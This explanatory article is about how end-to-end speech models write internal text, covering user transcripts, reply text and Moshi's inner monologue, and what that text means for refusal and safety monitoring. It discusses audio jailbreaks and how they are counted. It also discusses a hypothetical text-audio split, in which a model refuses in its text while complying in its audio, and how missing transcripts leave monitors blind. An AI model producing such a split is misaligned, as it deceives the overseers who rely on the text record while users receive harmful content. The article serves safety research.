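# Internal text in end-to-end speech models and its value for safety

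## Speech models, refusals and the kinds of internal text

An end-to-end speech model, which could power a voice assistant, takes in speech and produces speech itself, without separate programs for recognising the words, composing an answer and reading it aloud. Many of these models also write out what the user said, the reply they are about to speak, or both. The user may never see this text. It matters for safety because developers mostly use written text to teach language models to refuse harmful requests, so a speech model that writes text might recover some of what that training taught.

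### Cascades and end-to-end speech models

The older way to build a voice assistant is a cascade, which *WavChat* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes as three programs in a row. A speech recogniser turns the user's audio into text, a language model writes an answer, and a synthesiser turns the answer into audio. The language model handles only text. *WavChat* classes a system as end-to-end if its core language model can directly take in and generate representations of speech, and as cascaded otherwise.

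Cascades are still common. Arora, Chang and colleagues call them a strong baseline for many tasks in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025). But the language model in a cascade receives only a transcript, which loses most signs of sarcasm and distress. If the recogniser gets a word wrong, the language model can't check the recording. Running three programs in series also adds a delay that people notice in conversation.

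In Arora and colleagues' general scheme for an end-to-end model, a speech encoder turns the sound wave into a sequence of representations, an adapter reshapes these to fit the language model, the language model generates its output step by step, and a decoder turns that output back into a wave. As Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *STITCH*, most builders start from an existing text model and teach it to accept speech and emit codes for sound. The speech model therefore inherits what the text model had learned, including its safety training.

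Some models accept speech but answer only in text. They are not strictly end-to-end speech models, but safety researchers often study them because they process spoken input the same way. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes a chained pipeline (a cascade), a single speech-to-speech model, and GPT-Live, a full-duplex model, which can listen and speak at the same time. GPT-Live is a hybrid that handles the conversation itself and passes reasoning and tool use to a separate backend.

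### Audio tokens

A language model predicts the next token in a sequence from a fixed vocabulary. Sound is harder to split into tokens than text. *Neural audio codecs* (Volhejn, 2025) explains that ten seconds of audio can contain 160,000 measurements of the sound wave, so a small model that can look back over 2,048 of them covers 128 milliseconds, less than one word. Predicting speech one measurement at a time is slow and produces babble.

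The usual fix is a neural codec, a compressor that learns from recordings. Its encoder converts a short stretch of sound into a list of numbers. The codec then finds the nearest entry in a learned table and keeps only that entry's position, a whole number called an audio token. A decoder uses the tokens to rebuild an approximation of the wave. One table gives a rough copy, so codecs often add a second table for the error left by the first, then a third for the error that remains. Two tables of 1,024 entries each give over a million combinations, but each added table means another token for every stretch of sound.

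Arora and colleagues divide audio tokens into two families. Phonetic tokens represent the sounds of speech and drop much of what identifies the speaker, while codec tokens keep more of the acoustic detail. Some papers misleadingly call phonetic tokens "semantic", though they track something like phonemes and usually carry no meaning. Neither kind spells out words, so a filter that looks for dangerous phrases can't search audio tokens until a program converts them to text.

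### How a text model learns to refuse

A language model fresh from its first training continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Refusal comes afterwards. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out compactly. Developers collect pairs of a prompt x and a target response y. Most pairs are ordinary questions with good answers, and some are harmful prompts with polite refusals. Training then adjusts the model to lower this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

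L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the probability the model gives to the next token yₜ of the target response, given the prompt and the response so far. Lowering L makes each token of the refusal more probable when a prompt resembles the harmful ones in the training set. In a text model, the prompt x and the response y are both text.

Developers usually add a second stage. *RISA* (2026) describes the progression from human demonstrations, through reward models that learn from people's rankings of answers, to training on answers that the model has criticised and revised. In classic refusal training, the model either complies fully or declines outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's later approach, which scores the answer instead. The reward is helpfulness multiplied by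 safety, each between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe answer gets zero however helpful it is, while a partial answer or a refusal that points to a safe alternative can still get a positive reward.

Refusal is partly a habit of wording. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, note that a chat model that refuses almost always opens with something like "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", while one that complies opens with "Sure" or "Here". On the input side, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, use the term "refusal triggers" for the linguistic cues in the training data that set off a refusal. Some of those cues are harmless, which is why aligned models sometimes refuse innocent questions. None of this is a complete defence even in text, and Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, warn against treating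 it as one.

### Why the same request can fare differently as sound

Attaching a speech encoder to that text model changes the prompt x from a row of text tokens to a row of representations computed from a recording. The refusal examples contained nothing like these representations. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) argue that the model's refusal of spoken requests is fragile because it is inherited from text training and no audio-specific safety data has reinforced it.

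This is a special case of a problem that *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) calls "mismatched generalization", a term from earlier work by Wei and colleagues. A model learns its general abilities from an enormous amount of data and its safety behaviour from much less, so its abilities can extend to inputs that its safety behaviour doesn't cover. A speech model may understand a spoken request well enough to answer it but not recognise it as one it should refuse.

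The same gap also appears on harmless questions, which speech models tend to answer less accurately when they are spoken than when they are written. Researchers call this difference the modality gap, and *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) and *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) both look for its cause inside the model. If a model's general knowledge carries over only partly to spoken input, it would be surprising if its safety training carried over fully.

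Sound also gives an attacker more options, because they can change the speed, voice or background noise without changing the words. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in how models represent sound. Discrete tokens can discard acoustic cues that matter for safety, while continuous features keep those cues but leave more room for adversarial manipulation.

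Speech does not always weaken refusal. If the encoder places spoken words close enough to their written forms, the inherited refusal may carry over intact. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *VoxSafeBench* that it largely does for plainly worded harmful requests. How much protection is missing depends on the model and the attack.

A cascade avoids much of the problem because it converts every request to text before the language model receives it, so the model gets the kind of input its refusal training was designed for. Developers can also add their own checks between the stages. OpenAI suggests storing the transcript, running policy checks before the text agent responds, and generating speech only once an answer is approved. But those checks cover only what the recogniser wrote down. Wang and colleagues give the example of a child who asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb. The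 question looks harmless in a plain transcript, which omits the reason for caution, the child's voice.

### User transcript, reply text and reasoning text

An end-to-end speech model isn't made of separate components that pass text to one another, but it may still generate text. The original reason was to improve quality. Audio tokens are new to a model first trained on text, so mainstream methods generate text first and use it to guide the audio, as Chiang and colleagues note. Internal text means any text tokens the model generates while producing a spoken reply, and these can serve quite different purposes.

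Suppose a user says that a train leaves at 9:15 and the walk to the station takes twenty minutes, and asks when to set off. A model that wrote every kind of internal text would produce something like this:

| Kind of text | What the model writes | Does the user hear it? |
|---|---|---|
| User transcript | My train is at nine fifteen and the walk takes twenty minutes. When should I leave? | No |
| Reasoning text | 9:15 minus 20 minutes is 8:55. Allow 10 minutes' margin: 8:45. | No |
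| Reply text | Leave at a quarter to nine and you'll have ten minutes to spare. | Yes, as speech |

Only the user transcript is transcription in the ordinary sense of writing down existing sound. Reply text is closer to a script, because it comes before the speech. Chiang and colleagues write that such tokens "simply transcribe what the model will say next", but this uses "transcribe" loosely, since the sound may not exist yet.

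Reasoning text is the working that leads to an answer. In the "silent reasoning" mode of *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (2025), the part of the model that produces speech stays silent while the model generates reasoning tokens and starts speaking when the response begins. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) fills that silence with short spoken remarks about progress and keeps the raw reasoning unspoken. The wording of those remarks counts as reply text under the definitions above, because the user hears it.

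A speech model need not write every kind of internal text. SpeechGPT, an early design, writes down the user's words and then its own reply before it speaks. Moshi, a full-duplex model from the French laboratory Kyutai, handles the user's audio and its own on separate channels (Kyutai, 2024) and writes text only for its own speech. So a model can write out every word of its reply without writing down what the user said. Describing a speech model as "using text internally" can obscure this difference.

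In the train question, suppose the model misheard "nine fifteen" as "nine fifty". A user transcript would show the error directly. Someone with only the reply text, which would give a departure time of twenty past nine, would have to guess from the answer what went wrong, or would not notice. Similarly, a safety monitor that has only a reply beginning "Sure, the first step is" has to judge the answer without seeing the request.

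### What internal text might do for safety

Does internal text restore text-level refusal in a model that takes audio input? And can the text and audio be split, so that one contains something the other does not?

The argument for answering yes to the first question is that refusal training linked written prompts (x in the training formula) to written responses (y), and a user transcript restores both sides of that link. It puts the request back into writing before the reply starts, much as in a cascade. Reply text restores only the response side. The model can open with the familiar "I'm sorry" because it is producing text, but whatever prompts it to do so must still come from the audio. On this reasoning, a user transcript should help more than reply text alone. It may not, because the recording stays in the model's context and can still influence the reply, and the transcript can be wrong.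 Turning a text model into a speech model also requires further training, which may weaken the old refusals whatever the model writes.

The second question arises because the reply text and audio are separate outputs, and the user hears only the audio. Developers train the model on pairs in which the two match, so a match is likely but not guaranteed. A text-audio split is a case where they differ in meaning. A split is dangerous when the model refuses a request in the text but complies in the audio, because a monitor that reads the text would pass the exchange as safe while the user listened to the instructions. A model could produce a split by accident, or an attacker could try to cause one.

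### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to get around a model's safeguards and draw out content the model would normally refuse. For a speech model, the prompt can be a recording, which can work through its words or its sound.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply. The refusal rate is the share that a judge, usually another language model, counts as refused or safely answered. The two may not add up to 100 per cent, because speech models sometimes give garbled or off-topic replies, and researchers must decide how to count them.

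An attack success rate means little without a baseline. If a model already answers a third of harmful requests without an attack, an attack that succeeds a third of the time has added nothing. Maple and colleagues therefore test the same requests with and without the attack and report the drop in the share of safe responses, which they call the resilience gap. The choice of requests also matters, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) objects to test sets whose "harmful" prompts are not harmful.

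The judge also makes mistakes, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examines their effect when an attacker gets several tries and any one success counts. If the judge wrongly labels a safe reply harmful with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K tries is 1 − (1 − f)ᴷ. With f at 2 per cent and twenty tries, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have about a 33 per cent chance of being counted as jailbroken.

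Unlike text studies, studies of speech models have to choose whether to judge the text output or the audio. Roh and colleagues ran each model's text output through a classifier, and many studies of audio models do something similar. This is a sensible way to find out whether a spoken request changes what a model writes, but it cannot show whether the audio differs from the text. To check that, somebody has to listen to the audio, or run a separate speech recogniser over it and judge the transcript.

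## Designs that write text before speaking

The simplest way to get internal text from a speech model is to make it finish writing text before it generates any audio. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), at Fudan University, built *SpeechGPT* this way and named the sequence chain-of-modality. The model takes in the user's speech, transcribes it, writes the reply as text, and then generates audio tokens for the reply.

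### How SpeechGPT learned the order

SpeechGPT started as LLaMA-13B, a text model from Meta. Zhang and colleagues added audio tokens to its vocabulary so that the same network could predict either a piece of a word or a piece of sound. They then trained the model to continue speech from 60,000 hours of unlabelled audiobooks, and after that to convert speech to text and text to speech. It learned to write text before speaking only in the last stage of training.

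That stage needed spoken conversations, which were scarce, so the team took 37,969 written exchanges with replies shorter than 35 words. They used a program to convert both sides of each exchange into audio tokens. Each training example then had a spoken request, the same request in writing, a written reply, and that reply in speech.

In the training template, the user's side contains the spoken request and an instruction to work step by step by transcribing the request, composing a reply in text, and then saying it aloud. The model's side contains the transcript, the text reply, and the reply in audio tokens, each behind a short label. The model learns to write the labels too, so a developer's program can use them to extract the transcript or the text reply. The transcript is still the model's own output, and it appears on the model's side of the template, where a typed request normally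 would not. This placement affects refusals.

### The chain as a product of probabilities

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Chain-of-Modality Reasoning via Progressive Compression for Spoken Language Models*, write the chain out as probabilities. Call the user's speech Xˢ, the user transcript Xᵗ, the reply text Yᵗ and the spoken reply Yˢ. Every term also depends on the developer's standing instructions, left out here to keep the line short. The probability of one complete run is

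P(Xᵗ, Yᵗ, Yˢ | Xˢ) = P(Xᵗ | Xˢ) · P(Yᵗ | Xᵗ, Xˢ) · P(Yˢ | Yᵗ, Xᵗ, Xˢ)

The three factors correspond to transcribing, composing and speaking. The probability of a spoken reply on its own is the sum of this product over every possible transcript and reply text. In practice, every model instead writes one transcript and one reply text, and continues from them even if they contain mistakes.

A cascade has a similar formula with fewer dependencies:

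P(Xᵗ | Xˢ) · P(Yᵗ | Xᵗ) · P(Yˢ | Yᵗ)

Here the model uses the recording only in the first step, whereas in chain-of-modality the recording stays in the context throughout. The reply in chain-of-modality may therefore depend on something in the recording that is missing from the transcript.

Suppose a user asks aloud, "How long do pears keep in the fridge?" The model transcribes the word as "pears" with probability 0.9 and "bears" with probability 0.1 (all numbers here are invented). If the transcript is correct, the reply text gives advice about pears with probability 0.98. If it is wrong, the probability is still 0.4, because the question makes little sense for bears and the model can use the recording to correct the error. If the speech follows the reply text 99% of the time, and we ignore the tiny chance that it gives advice about pears when the text does not, the user hears advice about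 pears with probability 0.99 × (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.4), or about 0.91. Most of the shortfall comes from transcription errors.

There is evidence that the reply depends partly on the transcript. In *PSLM*, Mitsui, Mitsuda and colleagues (2024) trained a Japanese chain-of-modality model and ran the same weights with different transcripts. A judge model scored the reply text out of five. The average was 3.12 with the model's own transcript, 3.27 with one from a separate recogniser, and 3.50 with the correct wording. The test used ordinary questions, not harmful ones.

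### Models that write both texts, and models that write one

Spectron, a Google model from the same month as SpeechGPT, also writes both texts, but it uses spectrograms instead of audio tokens. A spectrogram records how the energy in a sound is spread across frequencies over time. Nachmani, Levkovitch and colleagues (2023) describe the training in *Spoken Question Answering and Speech Continuation Using Spectrogram-Powered LLM*. They cut each recording into an opening and a continuation. Given only the sound of the opening, the model has to produce its transcript, then the text of the continuation, and then the continuation's spectrogram. In use, it writes text until it produces an end marker, then generates the sound.

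Spectron puts no label between its transcript of the user's speech and its own continuation. The training loss treats the two as a single string, so the developers didn't have to work out exactly which word fell where the training audio was split. A safety monitor would have to detect where the user's words end and the model's begin.

Writing text before speaking seems to have improved accuracy. In Google's announcement, *Spoken question answering and speech continuation using a spectrogram-powered LLM*, Nachmani and Levkovitch (2023) compared several models on two sets of spoken questions. Spectron and SpeechGPT were the two most accurate on both sets, ahead of GSLM, AudioLM and TWIST, which write no text. Later designs added more steps. EMOVA, as Ji and colleagues describe it, transcribes the request, writes a reply, and then produces a speaking-style label along with the audio tokens.

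Other models write only their reply as text, not the user's speech. Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) built one called TGSLM, described in *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions*. After the user's speech, a switch marker triggers the reply, and the model alternates between writing a word and generating its sound. Chou and colleagues transcribed the spoken output and measured its perplexity, which is roughly how hard the wording is for another language model to predict. Writing the text lowered perplexity from 151.7, for a speech-only model, to 58.9.

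TGSLM only partly resembles chain-of-modality, because it doesn't finish its text before speaking. Moshi also writes only reply text, in a stream that runs alongside the audio.

### The cost in delay

Zhang and colleagues list the need to write a text reply first among SpeechGPT's limitations. Mitsui and colleagues give a formula for the wait between the end of the user's speech and the start of the model's, which in words is

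delay = fixed costs + (transcript tokens + reply tokens + opening audio tokens) ÷ tokens per second

In their simulation, converting sound to tokens and back and reading the prompt added a fixed delay of only 0.11 seconds. Writing a 15-token transcript and a 100-token reply, at an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, added another 2.3 seconds of silence. The average gap between speakers in human conversation is about 0.2 seconds, and the model's delay grows linearly with the length of its reply.

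In the PSLM paper's test, which used fairly short replies, the median delay for the full chain was 1.03 seconds. PSLM cut this to 0.54 seconds by generating reply text and speech in parallel, though it needs a separate recogniser to supply the user transcript.

Writing text before speaking is slower, but it can make answers more accurate. Feng and colleagues trained three designs on the same data, starting from the same small text model, and tested them on spoken general-knowledge questions. Chain-of-modality, which writes the text first, answered 56.00 per cent correctly, compared with 45.67 per cent for a design that alternates stretches of text and speech and 38.33 per cent for one that generates them in parallel. A cascade built from similar parts did best, at 60.33 per cent.

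The delay also gives a safety check time to run. Under chain-of-modality, the model writes the whole reply as text before the user hears anything, so a program can read all of it and block it if necessary. With a word-by-word design like TGSLM, the user may already have heard nine words by the time a check reads the tenth.

### Training the transcript away

If text causes the delay, one option is to train the model to use less of it. Yuen, Tse and Zhu (2024) tried this in *Internalizing ASR with Implicit Chain of Thought for Efficient Speech-to-Speech Conversational LLM*. Implicit chain of thought comes from work on text models that solve mathematics problems. The model first learns to write out its intermediate steps. Training then gradually removes those steps, so the model has to do the same work without writing it down.

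Yuen and colleagues applied the method to AnyGPT, a model built on LLaMA 2 that can process and generate speech. They first fine-tuned it on the full chain, using about 660,000 synthetic spoken exchanges. Then they deleted tokens from the start of the user transcript, one more every 500 training steps, until none were left. The finished model writes the reply text directly from the user's speech.

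The delay fell by 20 per cent, from 1.09 to 0.87 seconds (the paper's introduction gives 14.5 per cent, which doesn't match its own measurements). Two judge models compared the quality of the spoken replies by reading transcripts. They preferred the new model to the full chain 42.3 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be a tie, and to a model fine-tuned without transcripts 71.7 per cent of the time. Writing transcripts during training therefore seems to help even when the finished model no longer writes them.

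When Yuen and colleagues used the same method to train away the reply text as well, the model still produced grammatical speech, but the speech had little to do with the conversation. It answered a remark about how beautiful and peaceful the snow was with "That's such a great plan. I don't know what I want."

### Compressing the reasoning

Feng and colleagues wanted their model to reason in text before replying, which makes the wait even longer. Their design, ECoM Reasoning, deletes the user transcript and shortens the reasoning text, but keeps the full reply text. A separate program scores each reasoning token for importance, and the training examples keep only the top 40 per cent. The model, built on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, first learns the ordinary chain, then the chain with full reasoning, and finally the compressed version.

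They tested it on four sets of spoken arithmetic problems:

| Version | Average accuracy | Text tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-modality, no reasoning | 39.58% | 179 |
| Chain-of-modality, full reasoning | 57.74% | 97 |
| ECoM Reasoning | 60.66% | 30 |

The wait for the first speech token fell from 4.90 seconds with full reasoning to 1.60 seconds. The staged training was essential, since a model trained directly on the compressed format scored only 27.36 per cent. Cutting the text too far also lowered accuracy, to 53.25 per cent when 20 per cent of the reasoning was kept and 35.07 per cent when none was.

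Some other results isolate the effect of the user transcript. Accuracy was 54.69 per cent without the transcript but with full-length reasoning, about three points lower than with both. When the model answered general-knowledge questions without any reasoning, removing the transcript also lowered accuracy by about three points. A developer thinking only about speed and accuracy might well accept this modest loss for a faster reply.

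Shortening the reply text, by contrast, damaged the speech, whether or not the model had trained on shortened replies. Both teams could remove the user transcript with fairly little loss, but not the reply text. This is awkward for safety, because the user transcript is the part that puts the request back into the written form used in refusal training.

Some developers are trying to remove even more of the text. *MOSS-Speech* (2025) describes a model that speaks without writing anything first. On two sets of spoken questions, it came within about two points of GLM-4-Voice, a model that does write text, but on a third it scored 28.8 per cent and GLM-4-Voice scored 43.2. *AURAL* (2026) replaces written reasoning with internal numerical states, which makes the reasoning step about thirty times faster but leaves no reasoning text to read.

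### What a safety check loses

The designs leave quite different records for a monitor:

| Design | User transcript | Reasoning text | Reply text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | Yes, with a label | None | Yes, with a label |
| Spectron | Yes, joined to the reply text | None | Yes |
| AnyGPT after Yuen and colleagues' training | None | None | Yes |
| ECoM Reasoning | None | Fragments | Yes |
| TGSLM | None | None | Yes, one word at a time |
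| MOSS-Speech | None | None | None |

Without a user transcript, a developer who wants to check the request has to run a separate recogniser on the recording. Mitsui and colleagues measured 0.2 seconds for that step, nearly all the time that Yuen and colleagues saved, though the two groups used different hardware. The recogniser could run while the model composes its reply, so the delay may not be the main objection. A bigger problem is that the recogniser's transcript may not match how the speech model interpreted the recording.

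In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the question was about books in a shop's "bargain bin". The model with full text wrote "back room" in its transcript but still got the sum right, and anyone reading the text could see the mistake. The version with 40 per cent of the reasoning wrote only the numbers and a few words such as "sold" and "put", so if it had made the same mistake, the text would not have shown it.

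Compression can also remove the words that matter most for monitoring. In another example, the full reasoning begins with a statement that the user is asking a simple counting question, followed by the sum. The compressed version is "two apples one more". The deleted statement was unnecessary for arithmetic, but if a request were suspicious, a sentence about what the user is asking for could be the most useful one in the record. Feng and colleagues tested their reasoning compression only on mathematics, so it is unclear what would survive in that case.

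A speech model that writes no transcript may still hold one in some form in its internal states. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) reports that researchers can decode a transcript from those states. But a check that searches text for dangerous requests can't use this internal transcript.

### What the safety hope assumes

The formula for the chain makes it possible to state the safety hope exactly. Let π be the text model after refusal training, as in the training loss given earlier. The hope is that, for a harmful request,

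P(Yᵗ | Xᵗ, Xˢ) ≈ π(Yᵗ | Xᵗ)

Once the speech model has written the request down, it should be about as likely to write a refusal as the text model would be if someone had typed the same request. It would then say the refusal aloud, provided its speech follows the text.

Research on text models gives the idea some support. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) found that when a request arrived in an unusual script, having the model rewrite it plainly first restored refusals to the extent that the rewriting was accurate. But the researchers sent the rewritten request back as a new user message. In SpeechGPT's template, the text version of the request is part of the model's own output, which a model might treat differently from a user's message.

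The approximation can also fail if the transcript is wrong or the recording Xˢ makes the model more likely to comply. Learning to speak has also changed the model's weights, so it is no longer quite π. Roh and colleagues found that fine-tuning one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, on harmless questions in text generally weakened its refusals more than fine-tuning it on the same questions as audio. They attribute this to text training acting directly on the part of the model where refusal was learned. Chain-of-modality training includes a lot of text, so it could weaken refusals in a similar way, although a second model, AF3, showed the opposite pattern.

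The text model must also refuse harmful requests for the speech model to inherit that behavior. The original LLaMA had no refusal training, so any refusals in SpeechGPT must come from its later dialogue data. Zhang and colleagues describe SpeechGPT as harmless on the basis of a few sample conversations. In one, a user asks how to cheat their parents and the model advises against it. This is encouraging but is very weak evidence of how often the model would refuse.

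In designs without a user transcript, the middle factor becomes P(Yᵗ | Xˢ), and the model has to decide whether to refuse from the audio alone. Training might make up for this. Chou and colleagues also trained a version of TGSLM, given only the sound, to match the word predictions of a text model given the correct transcript. If the text model had learned to refuse, the same method might teach the speech model to refuse in the same cases. They used a base model without refusal training and tested for factual knowledge, so their work doesn't show whether it would.

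Models also differ in how much refusal a transcript would need to restore. Most of the models in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) were less safe with spoken requests than with written ones. But Wang and colleagues found that refusal largely carries over to speech, and they measured refusal rates above 91 per cent for every open model when there was no jailbreak. For models like those, a transcript of the user's speech could raise refusal of plainly harmful requests by only a few percentage points, so any larger benefit would have to come on disguised requests or under attack.

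## How Moshi writes text while it speaks

In chain-of-modality, the model writes its whole reply before speaking, so the user has to wait. Moshi avoids most of that wait by writing the reply word by word as it speaks. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) calls this stream of text the inner monologue.

### One frame at a time

Moshi divides time into 80-millisecond frames, or 12.5 per second. For each frame, its codec, Mimi, turns a speaker's sound into eight audio tokens. The first is phonetic (the paper calls it "semantic") and the other seven carry acoustic detail. Each frame holds eight tokens for the user's voice, eight for Moshi's, and one text token for the inner monologue, which makes 17 parallel streams.

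Running a large network separately for every token would be too slow. One speaker's audio takes up 100 tokens a second, while the same speech written in English needs only three or four text tokens a second. Moshi divides the work between two networks. The large one, the Temporal Transformer, runs once per frame. It has 32 layers and starts from the weights of Helium, a text model with 7 billion parameters. The small one, the Depth Transformer, has six layers and generates the tokens within each frame one at a time. Kyutai reported that Moshi can run in real time on a MacBook Pro.

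In each frame, the large transformer takes in the tokens from all earlier frames and produces a list of numbers, z, which summarises the conversation so far. A single layer turns z into a probability for each of 32,000 text tokens, and the program samples one. The small transformer uses z and that text token to generate the phonetic token, then the seven acoustic tokens in order. The user's eight tokens come from the microphone. Moshi also learns to predict these during training, but a live system doesn't use the predictions.

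If W is the text token and A₁ to A₈ are Moshi's audio tokens, the probability of one frame is

P(W, A₁ … A₈ | z) = P(W | z) · P(A₁ | W, z) · P(A₂ | A₁, W, z) · … · P(A₈ | A₁ … A₇, W, z)

Moshi generates text before sound, as in chain-of-modality, but does this 12.5 times a second instead of once per reply. The formula has no factor for a transcript of the user's speech. During training, each frame's text token counts as much as all the audio tokens in that frame combined.

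The formula leaves out a small delay between the phonetic token and the acoustic tokens. Défossez and colleagues found that speech was more stable when the acoustic tokens came slightly later, so the finished Moshi generates them one frame after the phonetic token. It therefore can't play a frame's sound until it has completed the next frame's step, which makes its theoretical response delay 160 milliseconds. The delay in practice is about 200 milliseconds.

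### Fitting words to frames

The text stream has 12.5 frames a second, and the words being spoken fill only three or four of them. Moshi fills the rest with two special tokens. PAD means there is no new text in this frame, and EPAD means the padding is over and a word starts in the next frame.

Défossez and colleagues made training examples by running the speech recogniser Whisper over their recordings to get each word and its starting time. They filled the text stream with PAD, then wrote in each word's tokens, one per frame, from the frame where the word starts. They put an EPAD just before each word, unless it would have overwritten part of the previous one. In conversational English, about 65 per cent of the resulting tokens are padding. EPAD isn't strictly necessary, but it helped the model by separating the decision to start a new word from the choice of word.

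Suppose Moshi turns down a request by saying "Sorry, I can't help." The text and sound might line up like this (the timings and the division into tokens are invented):

| Frame | Text token | Sound for that frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PAD | silence |
| 2 | EPAD | silence |
| 3 | Sorry | "s" |
| 4 | , | "o" |
| 5 | PAD | "rr" |
| 6 | PAD | "y" |
| 7 | EPAD | end of "y" |
| 8 | I | "I" |
| 9 | can | "c" |
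| 10 | ' | "a" |
| 11 | t | "n" |
| 12 | EPAD | "t" |
| 13 | help | "h" |
| 14 | PAD | "el" |
| 15 | PAD | "p" |
| 16 | PAD | silence |

The word "Sorry" appears in the text in frame 3. The first bit of its sound is ready to play one frame later, and the word ends four frames, or about a third of a second, after it appears in the text. So the text is ahead of the sound by a fraction of a word. A program monitoring the text receives "can" in frame 9 and has to wait until frame 10 for the rest of "can't". It doesn't receive "help" until the user has heard nearly everything before it.

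This gives far less warning than chain-of-modality. As with TGSLM, a fast enough monitor could block a word it flags, but not the words before it.

The padding also controls when Moshi talks. While the user speaks, Moshi's text stream fills with PAD and its audio tokens decode to near silence. Forcing an EPAD into the stream makes Moshi start talking immediately, and forcing a PAD keeps it quiet (Shih, Raj and colleagues, 2025, *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?*). *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) describes an experiment that connected two copies of Moshi and lowered the score of PAD to make them take turns more often. A developer could use the same control to cut Moshi off when a monitor flags its text.

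### No text for the user's words

This text covers only Moshi's own speech. Défossez and colleagues leave the user's speech untranscribed because transcribing it in real time would be difficult, and because relying on a separate recogniser would go against their aim of building a single speech-to-speech model. These are engineering reasons, and the researchers do not discuss at this point whether a transcript of the user's speech would be useful for safety.

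Because of this choice, Moshi has to use the audio of a request to decide whether to refuse it, and a monitor reading Moshi's text sees only Moshi's side of the conversation. That text could be "Yes, two spoonfuls should be enough" whether the user asked about soup or about poisoning someone.

In the first stage of audio training, on 7 million hours of recordings, Moshi's text stream contained the words of every speaker. In later stages, the team picked one speaker to play Moshi's part and kept only that person's text. Moshi's weights may therefore retain some ability to transcribe other speakers, although the model no longer does this.

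Real-time transcription also looks easier now than it did in 2024. Hu, Ferchichi and colleagues at NVIDIA added it to another full-duplex model in *Enabling Streaming User Transcription in Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Models* (2026). They gave the model a second text output for the user's words, alongside the one for its reply, and trained both together. The user transcript had an average word error rate of 10.21 per cent, slightly lower than the rates of two dedicated streaming recognisers they compared it with. Adding the transcript had little effect on turn-taking in most of their tests.

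The transcript may still come too late to help with a refusal. It runs 1.2 seconds behind the user's speech, and the model starts its reply about 0.43 seconds after the user stops, so roughly the last three-quarters of a second of the request is not yet transcribed when the reply begins. If the user asks "How do I get into a locked car that isn't mine?", the transcript may be missing "that isn't mine", the words that matter most for deciding whether to refuse.

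### Moving the text earlier or later

In conversation, Moshi's text and sound share the same frame. Défossez and colleagues found that delaying the sound turns the design into a speech synthesiser, because the text then determines what is said, and that delaying the text instead turns it into a speech recogniser.

In the speech recognition version of Moshi, the text runs two seconds behind the audio. The program feeds the model a real recording, ignores its audio predictions, and keeps the text it generates. The model has already heard each word by the time it writes it, so the audio determines the text. This version got 5.7 per cent of words wrong on a standard set of read English, compared with 3.6 per cent for a dedicated recogniser with a similar delay.

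For speech synthesis, the audio runs two seconds behind the text, and a script supplies the words. The model can output PAD and EPAD tokens freely, which sets the rhythm. When it would output anything else, the program inserts the next word of the script instead. A small bonus to the score of the padding tokens slows the speech down. In this setup the text determines the audio, and the result was fairly accurate, with a word error rate of 4.7 per cent.

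The two versions have the same architecture, training loss and data, but each needs its own training run with the new delay. Developers can't convert a finished Moshi from one version to the other by changing a setting. The shared first stage of training prepared the model for both by randomly varying the delay, with text up to 0.6 seconds ahead of or behind the audio.

Conversation falls between these cases, and neither stream fully determines the other. Moshi generates the text token first within each frame, so it normally picks a word in text as it begins to say that word. But z, and therefore the next text token, also depends on the sound Moshi has already made and everything the user has said.

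A monitor reading the text has time to act only when the text comes before the sound, and this helps only if the model then says what it wrote. Text that comes after the sound can still be an accurate record of what the user heard.

Newer recognisers also build on this idea. *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR* (2026) describes a version with one token for waiting and another for the start of a word. *Look Less, Hear Better* (2026) places each word at an adjustable delay after the word ends. Training uses different delays for different recordings, so a single model can run with a short delay for speed or a longer one for accuracy.

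### What the text stream adds

Défossez and colleagues trained Moshi with and without the inner monologue to find out how much it helped. In one test, each version continued a three-second recording. Whisper transcribed the result, and a small language model scored how predictable the wording was, with a lower loss meaning more predictable language. Adding the text stream lowered the loss from 3.65 to 2.77. The other design changes in the comparison had together lowered it from 4.36 to 3.65.

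The transcripts also grew from 602 to 1,920 characters. The team treats length as a sign of quality, since weak models tend to fall silent.

The difference was larger still on spoken questions. The last column below shows Helium's accuracy when it received the questions in writing:

| Question set | Moshi without text | Moshi with text | Helium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Questions | 9.2% | 26.6% | 32.3% |
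| Llama Questions | 21.0% | 62.3% | 75.0% |
| TriviaQA | 7.3% | 22.8% | 56.4% |

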